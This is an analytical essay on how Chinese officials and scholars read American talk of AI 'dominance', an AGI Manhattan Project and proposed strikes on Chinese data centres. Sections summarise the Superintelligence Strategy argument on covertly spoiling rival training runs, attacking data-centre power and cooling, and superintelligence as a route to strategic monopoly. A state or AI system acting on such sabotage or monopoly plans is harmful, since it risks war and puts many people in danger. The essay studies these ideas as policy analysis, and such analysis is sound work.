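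The language was grander in July 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan's introduction, which the Washington think-tank CNAS reprinted with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (On the government's *AI Action Plan* website the benefits are "economic and security" ones.) In a White House release (2025) about the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the goal was that "the world continues to run on American technology".

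In September 2026 Trump told reporters that America was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". In a social media post that followed, he wrote that America was leading "China, and all others". The conservative site Townhall printed both statements in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). The words "and all others" suit the hegemony reading, since they rank every country below the United States. But in the post he was mostly attacking Americans who want to limit AI, and the Associated Press treated it that way in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

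### A complaint on behalf of every country

The complaint about hegemony in AI is that a few countries and companies will own the technology and write the rules that everyone else has to live with. If Washington lifted every chip control, the charge of containment would no longer apply, but a Kenyan health ministry that ran its hospitals on American models, under American terms of service, would be no better off. Chinese officials therefore address the complaint about hegemony to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America at least as much as to Washington.

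Xi Jinping set out the official position in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road programme, through which China builds infrastructure abroad. Many of the governments he had in mind were therefore present. Under the initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Beijing also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains, and it wants developing countries to have a larger voice. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. Officials can't have drafted the text overnight, so it is better evidence of a settled position than of anger at those controls.

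Li Qiang, the premier and China's second-ranking leader, returned to the theme on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Reporters linked the speech to the American Action Plan, which the White House had published three days earlier, though Li named no country. Beijing usually complains about governments, but Li treated corporate control as part of the same problem.

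The Foreign Ministry's shortest statement of the idea came on 5 June 2026, when spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about the global AI race. She answered that AI "should not be owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry", as Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports. Taken literally, this applies to China too, since it is also a major country. Mao had been much blunter in 2022, when she responded to new chip controls by accusing the United States of protecting its "sci-tech hegemony". The 2026 question was more general, and it came a few weeks after Trump and Xi had met.

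Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented her answer as a rebuke to "Western hype", a phrase absent from her quoted remarks. The newspaper then quoted Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, who said that American and Chinese companies still cooperate on models, robotics and open-source software. This is an odd addition to a complaint about domination, and it suggests that in June the paper was trying to calm readers as well as criticise America.

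In a speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi himself called for open source and shared benefits, and rejected stretching the idea of national security to limit other countries' access to technology, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun applied the same argument to the quarrel over Amodei's essay. Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance* reports his argument that exclusive blocs would hinder innovation, particularly in developing countries. Khaama is an Afghan agency, so the message reached at least some of its intended audience.

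These officials seldom name the United States when they talk about equal access. This is partly diplomatic habit, but it also lets a Brazilian or Indonesian minister who buys technology from both China and the United States endorse equal access without taking sides. The most direct official wording came in the distillation dispute, where China was defending its own companies and the Commerce Ministry accused America of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry".

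### Victor Gao's "never"

Victor Gao told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia in September 2026 that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" in everything from drones and ballistic missiles to everyday software. *AI becomes the new arms race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported both remarks, citing the South China Morning Post.

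In the headline there, "China" warns the United States. The Peruvian newspaper La República went further in *China desafía a Estados Unidos en la carrera por la inteligencia artificial* (2026) and described Gao as Beijing's representative. He is vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a well-connected Beijing think-tank that describes itself as non-governmental, and he often argues China's case on foreign television. He cannot commit China to forbidding anything, so his statement is poor evidence of policy, though it indicates what a prominent commentator may say abroad without trouble at home.

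Dong Jun, the defence minister, speaks for the government. On 16 September he opened the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual defence conference, which drew delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). He asked governments to consult one another on governance and to hold security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea. He did not accuse anyone of seeking dominance in the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

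Gao objected to one country controlling a vital technology, but his remedy also undercuts that complaint, because it relies partly on China's control of vital materials. La República quotes him as saying that China is committed to promoting its own AI leadership because it will not allow another country to dominate. He added that China's control of rare earths, minerals that weapons makers need, would make it hard for the United States to use AI for harmful ends.

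The American economist Jeffrey Sachs told the same forum that Washington could not possibly keep a dominant position in the world, for economic, military and other reasons. Like Gao, Sachs criticised Washington, but if he is right, China does not need to prevent American dominance.

### The fear of a company monopoly

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a personal version of this fear on his WeChat blog in mid-September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an essay for ChinaTalk, translates long passages. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and he would lose his speciality anyway.

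Liu sees two possible futures. One is communism, in which much greater production raises everyone's standard of living, though he breaks off there, worried that censors will block the post. The other is "Cyberpunk 2077", named after a video game set in a city ruled by corporations, in which a few technology companies hold most resources and a tiny minority uses the best AI while everyone else has only weak versions. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) adds that Liu expected social mobility to become increasingly hard.

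Liu thinks companies should supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI, which he writes would, "to put it dramatically", be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This grotesque comparison made the post famous. NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb* reports that Liu feared Anthropic *achieving* AGI first, but the passage is about Anthropic *controlling* it. A company could reach AGI first and then share it, which is what Liu hopes DeepSeek would do.

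The Korean broadcaster SBS reports that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote that it was his personal view, not the company's position, and that he had not set out to write about Anthropic. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to delete it. Zhang notes that the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically.

Like Li Qiang, Liu worries about a few companies, but he does not accuse the American government of anything. The future he fears would be just as bad if the company in charge were Chinese. He also asks readers to imagine Anthropic controlling the best AI "forever", which is closer to a decisive advantage than anything the ministries have said about American policy. But a company would hold that advantage, so the post is not evidence that Chinese engineers think Washington is planning to gain one.

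Zhang argues that Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs, citing a conversation she had at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. She explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. Amodei thinks that democracy is better than authoritarian rule and that AI may multiply national power enormously, so he concludes that democracies must keep the lead. The man found this too simple to believe and asked whether that was all.

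In her account, political analysts in Beijing read the same American blogs and papers as their counterparts in Washington, but they look to company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive and expect to find a coordinated plan against China. She traces the habit to the Maoist decades. Chinese engineers were friendlier at first, having grown up in an international profession whose hopes they thought they shared with their American colleagues. Now that some of those colleagues seem to be fighting a new Cold War, the engineers are furious. Commenters on Chinese technology forums called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human".

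The first half of her argument fits the commentators who answered Amodei's essay, most of whom attributed it to Anthropic's commercial interests. The evidence for the second half is weaker. People who comment under a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, and some of the insults she quotes are about wealth and power, not China. State media had also been trying to sway opinion of Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that in August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster accused Claude of covertly monitoring its users. The engineers also have a concrete grievance, since Anthropic refuses to serve any company with majority Chinese ownership.

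If Amodei only wants profits, his critics should expect him to drop the campaign against China once it costs more than it earns, but if he believes what he writes, they should expect him to continue even at a loss. In that case, Chinese critics are right that he wants America and its allies to stay ahead, but wrong about his reasons.

### What kind of dominance

American officials have mostly used "dominance" to mean market share, rather than military superiority or control of AGI. According to the White House summary of the Action Plan, America must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and turn its lead into a lasting alliance. Alex Capri, in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, likewise thinks the plan puts first the worldwide dominance of the American "tech stack", the chips, data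 centres and models that a customer can buy together.

Dominance also has a military meaning, sometimes for the same speakers. David Sacks, who defined victory as a world running on American technology, also said on his podcast that drones and robots would make up the armies of the future. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which quotes him, describes the alternative to American leadership as a world dominated by communist China. An official who thinks this way may see little point in separating commercial dominance from military dominance, because chip sales pay for the research that later produces weapons.

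Control of AGI is nearly absent, and none of the thirty aims in the White House summary mentions AGI. The administration has since adopted the grander term "super intelligence", but the White House's *Lead the World in SI* treats it as one more industry to promote, alongside digital assets and advanced manufacturing. The phrase seems to be a new name for AI in general. This creates the reverse of the problem with 通用人工智能. A faithful Chinese translation of "super intelligence" will lead readers to think that Washington has a national strategy for machines far beyond human ability, when the page mostly describes deregulation and supply chains.

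The hegemony reading has good support in the American texts if "dominance" means selling the technology and setting the standards. According to those texts, whoever has the largest ecosystem sets the global standards, and America intends to have the largest, which is close to the definition of hegemony used here. Two of the plan's thirty aims go beyond selling. They are to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and to align other countries' protection measures with America's.

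This reading has two difficulties. First, a standard that spreads because customers like the product is different from a rule imposed on them, and customers can leave. Anadolu (2026), the Turkish state news agency, reported Mao Ning's June statement alongside spending data from Ramp, a corporate payments company, showing DeepSeek as the top "trending" software vendor among Ramp's business customers. If American businesses are trying Chinese models, the rest of the world can too. Second, China does not reject every set of AI rules that Washington promotes. Townhall reports that all the G20 countries, including China, agreed in August 2026 to the American-backed Carolina Principles, which favour light regulation of AI. The principles are non-binding, so signing them committed Beijing to little.

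Chinese critics rarely separate the three meanings, and each tends to choose the one closest to their own job. Li Qiang and Mao Ning talk about access. Gao talks about weapons, though he treats missiles and ordinary software as the same problem. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the magazine *China Cyberspace* about cyberattacks, espionage and the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new risk. Of these critics, only Liu Shengyu worries about AGI.

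Chinese news reports usually translate "dominance" as 主导地位, a leading or controlling position, which is much milder than 霸权 (hegemony). A commentator who calls the American goal 霸权 adds a judgement, and readers who see only the commentary may not know that.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, comes closest to explaining how the meanings of dominance get confused. He told a forum in Hong Kong that Silicon Valley had taught Washington to think that "as one company squashes other companies, one country will squash other countries". Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must*, report that he thought this might be wrong. The analogy does look poor, because a search engine that loses its users closes, while a country that loses the AI market still has an army, a government and a reason to build its own models. Lee was a senior manager at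 Google and has since competed with American companies, so he knows this way of thinking and has an interest in discrediting it.

### China's own bid for influence

The American counter-charge is that China wants to set the rules itself, and some Chinese headlines support it. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, China announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year before. *Global Times* celebrated with interviews of three experts, titled *Beyond competition: How China leads new paradigm for global AI governance* (2026). "China leads" is hard to reconcile with the claim that major countries should not own the technology. Capri, who does not admire the American plan, calls the United States and China the two "AI hegemons" and says both have pursued techno-nationalist agendas.

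Open models, whose published weights let anyone download, run and alter them, are the more important case. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, discusses how publishing open models has become a geopolitical position for Beijing. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, now build on Chinese ones. The White House also hopes to gain from open models, and encouraging them is one of the Action Plan's thirty aims.

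Chinese writers reply that technology anyone can freely use is not a means of control. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a *Global Times* article, cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone may download, and calls it the largest open-source model in the world. Mao Ning says China's initiatives aim for an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment".

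The slogans have a good argument behind them. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models in June 2026, users around the world lost them. Beijing couldn't cut off a copy of Kimi K3 already stored on a server in Nairobi. Relying on open Chinese models therefore gives Beijing less power over a country than relying on closed American models gives Washington, at least for models the country has already downloaded.

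But running a model is harder than downloading it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, so an operator would need roughly twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold it in memory, and more to serve many users. Compression can halve the memory needed. Few schools or clinics own such equipment, so most users would have to rent it from a large cloud company, and Washington still has considerable influence over who may buy the chips. Open models therefore reduce poorer countries' dependence on American AI companies much more than they reduce the effect of American chip rules. The Straits Times also carried a description of these models as cheaper but slightly less advanced, so a country that depends on them does not get the equal access Xi promised in 2023.

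Beijing could also stop the open release of Chinese models. Trivium China Podcast says only a major security incident could change the government's view of open releases, and suggests, based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, that it would end them before disclosing what had happened. Countries that had built on Chinese models could keep using the ones already released, but would have no say over whether they got new ones.

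## Whether an AI Manhattan Project is read as a bid for decisive advantage

A country that dislikes its AI supplier can look for another, even if the options are poor, but it would have no alternative if one government held a decisive advantage that no rival could overcome. The American proposal that sounds most like a bid for such an advantage came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024.

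### What the commission recommended

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The report asks Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also asks Congress to direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before all others. The commissioners approved the report unanimously.

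The commissioners gave almost no grounds for the proposal. They write in their summary of competition over new technologies that whoever leads in technologies that reward the first mover will "tip the balance of power in its favor". But they put America ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models in their key findings on AI, and mention no Chinese AGI programme there. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critique published the same day, the commissioners refer to AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always where they recommend racing for it. One of them, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

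The critique also points out that the commissioners define AGI in one sentence both as a system at least as good as people and as one that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, so nobody could say when such a project had succeeded. Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, made a similar complaint in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he calls the policy radical and finds no justification for it in the chapter on technology.

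Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained his reasoning to Axios early in 2025, after DeepSeek's models had startled Washington. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise America at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. This is an argument for insurance that would apply whatever China was doing. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

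The commissioners wrote of "U.S. AGI leadership" but did not promise a decisive advantage or say what Washington would do with AGI. Still, a reader in Beijing would almost certainly notice that the original Manhattan Project ended with a weapon that only one country had.

### The American prediction of sabotage

Four months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that such a project would frighten Beijing into attacking it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

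Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still deter a nuclear attack, for example with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also overcome nuclear deterrence, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. This is practically the same as a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could create such a monopoly because it would speed up all later military research, and they compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

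Beijing would then face a threat to its survival however the American project turned out. If the Americans built superintelligence and controlled it, they could dictate terms to China. If they lost control of it, it might kill everyone. In both cases China would be better off stopping the project before it finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues think China could probably sabotage an American project. Spies could read the developers' messages, and hackers or insiders could quietly spoil the training of a model. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the Americans might not notice. If covert sabotage failed, China could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then fire missiles at the data centre, although they think missiles would be unnecessary. Moving the computers deep underground would protect them from missiles but not from hackers, and construction would take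 three to five times as long. They therefore expect every bid for a monopoly to provoke sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Cold War mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that "China would not sit idle", but it cites no Chinese text for this claim and relies on general reasoning about states and on nuclear history. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these precedents suggest that governments may think hard about prevention and then decide against it. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a better precedent. But Iran was much weaker than the countries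 that attacked it, while China would be attacking a nuclear power stronger than itself.

They also make the commission's proposal sound more threatening than it was. They describe a compound in the American desert whose "stated goal" is superintelligence and a strategic monopoly. The commissioners asked for contracts with companies and the pursuit of AGI, but stated neither goal.

The prediction is about a real project, but the commissioners could only recommend one, so Chinese reactions to their recommendation can't show whether Beijing would sabotage an American AGI programme. The reactions can help to show whether Chinese analysts see the idea as a bid for monopoly, and the argument depends on Beijing seeing it that way.

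### A ministry expert's lessons from the plan

In Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), an expert at CCID, an institute under China's industry ministry, discussed the proposal six weeks after the commission published it. Very little of the article supports its accusatory headline, and newspaper editors usually write the headlines.

The expert says the plan's first aim is to maintain American technological dominance "on the global stage", but the reasons given are about productivity. AGI, in the expert's view, will make a country more competitive because it will be useful for everything from automated production to decision support. The second aim is economic growth, and the expert expects AGI to stimulate cloud computing, big data and the internet of things, the network of connected machines and sensors. The expert also predicts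 that Washington will probably spend more on research and set up dedicated funds. The article mentions no weapons except the atomic bombs of the 1940s, in a description of the original project taken from Reuters. The expert does not suggest that AGI would threaten China's security.

The article ends with three lessons favourable to the idea. Governments should treat innovation as a strategic priority, plan for the long term, and concentrate resources on the hardest problems. The expert, an adviser to the industry ministry, says the original Manhattan Project worked because America could mobilise the best scientists, engineers and equipment, so a government facing a major technological challenge needs to coordinate people, materials and money. Chinese readers would recognise the Party's own slogan about concentrating strength to accomplish big things, and the article in effect presents the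 American commission as recommending China's method.

Under the definitions used here, this is a weak version of the hegemony reading. The expert thinks Washington wants to stay first, but doesn't mention it setting rules for other countries or gaining a decisive advantage. The expert calls the plan a "call to action for other nations" to take innovation seriously, which implies that they still have a chance of catching up.

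One reason to discount this calm is that the article may be a reaction to a somewhat different plan from the one the commissioners proposed. The expert describes AGI as something that improves factories and upgrades industries, which sounds more like the general-purpose sense of 通用人工智能 than like a machine that surpasses the sharpest human minds. Someone who thought the Americans were planning a large programme for versatile software would have no reason to fear a monopoly.

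In the article, the CCID expert wants other countries to learn from an American project, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect Beijing to disable it. A government could do both, but copying the project is much cheaper than disabling it and carries no risk of war.

### Why Li Yan thinks the Genesis Mission is no Manhattan Project

Chinese analysts had an actual American programme to judge after Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. American officials planned to combine the government's scientific data, its national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities, and to work with large technology companies. They wanted AI to aid research on nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. They called the mission the largest gathering of federal scientific resources since the Apollo programme and compared it to the Manhattan Project.

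Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think-tank, rejected the comparison two weeks later. Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, an article for the website China-US Focus, agrees with the officials about their ambition. The mission is a major effort to "solidify" American dominance in AI, and although the order names no country, Li thinks it is clearly aimed at China. Washington has realised that chip embargoes and spending by big companies are not enough. (Li also says that in the order Trump admits America lags behind China in scientific progress, which is hard to square with an order that names no country.)

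Li's main objection is that the world has changed since the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime effort to build a weapon before Nazi Germany did. Technology, talent and capital now cross borders, much software is open, and in Li's view no country can monopolise a technology any more. China also has a strong industrial base, good researchers and a huge market. Li therefore describes the contest in AI as a protracted war across everything from hardware to applications.

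AI also differs from the atomic bomb in how it develops. Building the bomb meant solving particular problems in physics and engineering to reach a single breakthrough. AI improves continually as people refine data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from spreading through the economy. Li adds that nobody can predict which approach will succeed, and cites Chinese companies' algorithmic advances under chip restrictions as proof that progress doesn't depend on computing power alone. Officials who try to steer discovery from one central platform will probably underestimate how scattered innovation is.

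Li also has practical doubts. The Trump administration cut federal research funding while announcing a project that needs steady money for years, and Trump's time in office is limited. The mission is supposed to help solve energy problems, but it will first use a great deal of electricity from an ageing grid. Government departments, laboratories, universities and rival companies would have to share data and intellectual property. Li concludes that the Manhattan label is little more than a political rallying point.

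These are good reasons to doubt the comparison. The Genesis Mission uses AI for science and is not a programme to build AGI, so officials chose a misleading analogy. For the same reason, the article is only indirect evidence of how Li would read the commission's proposal.

Li and the CCID expert disagree about the approach as well as the label. The expert admires the concentration of resources and recommends it to others, while Li thinks this model does not suit AI. Their disagreement shows that even analysts at institutes attached to powerful ministries can read an American plan differently.

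Li's view that technology can no longer be monopolised also conflicts with a premise of *Superintelligence Strategy*, because sabotage makes sense for Beijing only if its leaders think an American lead in AI could become permanent. If they agree with Li, they should expect an American Manhattan Project to waste money and electricity, and they would have little reason to risk a war to stop it. But Li works at a think-tank that belongs to an intelligence service, and was writing in English for China-US Focus, a site read mainly by foreigners. If that service were preparing to sabotage American laboratories, its analysts would not disclose it there.

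### AI and the nuclear second strike

Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, comes much closer to describing a decisive advantage, but he writes about military AI in general and doesn't mention an AI Manhattan Project. His essay appeared in June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Most of the collection's other essays are about AGI policy and cooperation.

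Qi argues that military AI becomes more dangerous as the scale of its use grows. In a single engagement, it makes soldiers and weapons faster and more precise, and a failure usually does limited damage. Across a theatre of war, commanders who use it to combine intelligence and direct fire can act so quickly that an accident might turn into a battle before anyone could stop it. The danger is greatest when AI affects nuclear weapons.

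Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so it relies on hiding missiles well enough for some to survive. Qi argues that AI makes it easier for the stronger country to find and hit the other's nuclear forces, so that weakening the other's second strike becomes "a possibility and a temptation". The weaker country, doubting that its missiles would survive, may "at least in theory" face a dilemma that Qi gives in English as "use it or lose it". It might launch early out of fear, even if its opponent had no plan to attack.

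This mechanism could produce a decisive advantage in the strict sense, because a country that could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons could also dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry, and suggest that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher or make the oceans transparent enough to find submarines. Qi also gives a reason why an enemy might risk a surprise strike with AGI, which Rong and Hu had not explained when they told army officers to guard against one.

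Qi describes a danger that would exist whatever either government wanted. He does not accuse Washington of having given in to the temptation, or say which country is stronger, though few readers will doubt that it is the United States. His essay is evidence that a Chinese security scholar takes the military route to a decisive advantage seriously, but not that he thinks Americans want AGI for this purpose.

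Qi judges both countries' intentions more harshly in a passage on the arms race. International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for two countries that want only to be safe but frighten each other by arming. The classic remedy is reassurance, since neither wants what the other fears. Qi thinks military AI is not a security dilemma but something worse, because neither country is content with the status quo and each hopes that new technology will change it in its own favour. He thinks that even the country that wins the race may end up less secure.

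This is unusually frank for a Chinese scholar to publish. Beijing says repeatedly that it does not engage in an AI arms race with other countries. Qi quotes that line and notes that American commanders have also tried to signal restraint, but he writes that in practice neither country will let itself look weak. He accuses both governments of wanting to change the balance of power, a charge usually made against the United States. If he is right, American promises that an AGI project had peaceful aims would not reassure Beijing much, and Chinese promises should not reassure Washington.

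He doesn't prove it, though. He also writes that the two countries are arming because each fears falling behind, which is what one would expect in a security dilemma. Fear and ambition can lead to the same purchases, and he offers no evidence that would distinguish between them.

To reduce the nuclear danger, he mainly proposes a principle such as no first use, or a mutual pledge to that effect. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, so the pledge would require nothing new of Beijing. The United States has never made the same promise. The pledge would also leave part of the problem he raises unsolved, since an attacker might use AI to guide conventional missiles onto the launchers.

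Qi's second proposal is more original. He wants Beijing and Washington to have a channel for checking facts during an AI incident, rather than a hotline for settling the crisis. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, disguised or still spreading. They would exchange a short standard report giving the time of the incident, the sectors affected, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of disguise, and what they had done to contain it. They would leave blame for later.

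Such a channel would make sense if Qi expected the world that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They recommend that states improve their cyberattacks on rival AI projects, partly because an attack on a training run can pass for an ordinary failure and cause little diplomatic trouble. Qi sees this ambiguity as a danger, because a government that cannot tell an accident from an attack may retaliate for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues see part of this problem and want both countries to agree in advance on which acts of sabotage are more serious than others, but they have no good answer for an accident that is mistaken for sabotage.

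Qi's colleagues know the sabotage argument. That same month, CISS (2026) summarised a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, in its digest of foreign research. In the paper, Philip Root, a former Pentagon research official, models the competition for AGI as a game with several stages. The two countries would gain most by cooperating, but in his model each has reason to damage the other's software and hardware. They avoid this only if both recognise that misuse, uncontrolled AI and the spread of the technology could destroy them together. The compiler at Tsinghua neither endorsed nor disputed the paper, so the digest shows what Chinese experts were reading but not what they concluded.

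### What Chinese contacts told visitors

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and published notes on his conversations there, titled "Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire". He found considerable technical competence but little money or will for a race to AGI. When he asked what might get the government interested, most people said they did not know. One suggestion was that the quickest way would be a prominent AI project led by the American state, especially one that openly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that anyone who wants to keep America's lead should stop calling for such a project and hope that Beijing stays uninterested.

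The suggestion is plausible. Chinese officials have often responded to American programmes with their own, and the CCID expert's "call to action", which came within weeks, was a small example. But the suggestion is weak evidence. Most of the people asked had no answer, and Todd did not publish their names, so readers cannot tell whether they had ever dealt with a minister. They were also guessing about a decision that Xi and a few colleagues would make in private. They expected Beijing to build faster, not to turn to sabotage. And a government might copy an American project because it did not want to miss out, without thinking that the Americans were after permanent superiority.

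Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long predicted China's scientific rise, returned from Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 with a similar impression. It reached many readers through a paraphrase by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which Obsolete reprinted. In Gwern's version, there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race, and the Chinese were happy for the Americans to chase AGI because they expected to copy the result and sell it more cheaply.

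Hsu's own claim was narrower. He reported a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise, and said that much of the conversation was about AI and the chip war. Someone confident of withstanding American pressure could still be alarmed by a government programme for AGI. Gwern himself thought Beijing would change course if America reached AGI first, and would start a race of its own as soon as it saw AGI was possible.

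### The suggestion of strikes on data centres

By 2026 Americans were discussing how to sabotage Chinese AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had emphasised the danger of China sabotaging American AI. In March a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about reported Pentagon talks with AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, to find weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks on power supplies among its methods of sabotage, but the reporter had asked about preparations for war, and Mao answered with a familiar complaint about hacking.

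Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama White House and is now at the Washington think-tank CNAS, went further in August with *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), which imagines a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. One of his nine recommendations is that officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how Washington should intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his ranking of the options, in which cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous choice. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

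Stokes was planning for a contingency that he considered uncertain. He writes that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He also thinks AGI is not yet the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be.

Chinese media reported the suggestion within a day of the event. The nationalist news site Guancha ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), or "'Utterly reckless': American think-tank goes so far as to propose attacking Chinese data centres". The quoted phrase came from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The headline overstates the proposal, since Stokes wanted officials to study and prepare for strikes, not carry them out now.

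The article itself is more careful. Guancha notes that a think-tank's report is not a government decision, but argues that openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. It leaves out Stokes's judgement that China is not especially focused on AGI, which would have been a good argument against strikes.

Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute the following day. According to the report's headline, he thought Americans were talking this way because they were getting rattled (急了). This is almost the opposite of reading such talk as a bid for decisive advantage, since a country confident of an unbeatable lead would not need to bomb its rival's computers.

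Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* makes the longest argument. The writer stresses that CNAS is close to power, noting that Kurt Campbell, later Biden's coordinator for Asian affairs, helped to found it, and fears that its staff could carry extreme ideas into official policy. The point is fair, since people do move between think-tanks and government in Washington, but it falls well short of showing that there is a plan. The writer also warns that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that China "will not let this fantasy succeed".

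Stokes had considered using force to keep another country from getting AGI. This supports the charge of seeking decisive advantage better than anything in the commission's report, because it fits the second half of the definition, keeping rivals from catching up. The writer instead describes a policy of containment that has "slipped from a contest over rules into fantasies of force", and blames a mindset of technological hegemony. *Global Times* makes the same charges against chip controls. The writer mentions AGI only as what the strikes are meant to prevent, and never discusses what Washington would do if it alone had AGI.

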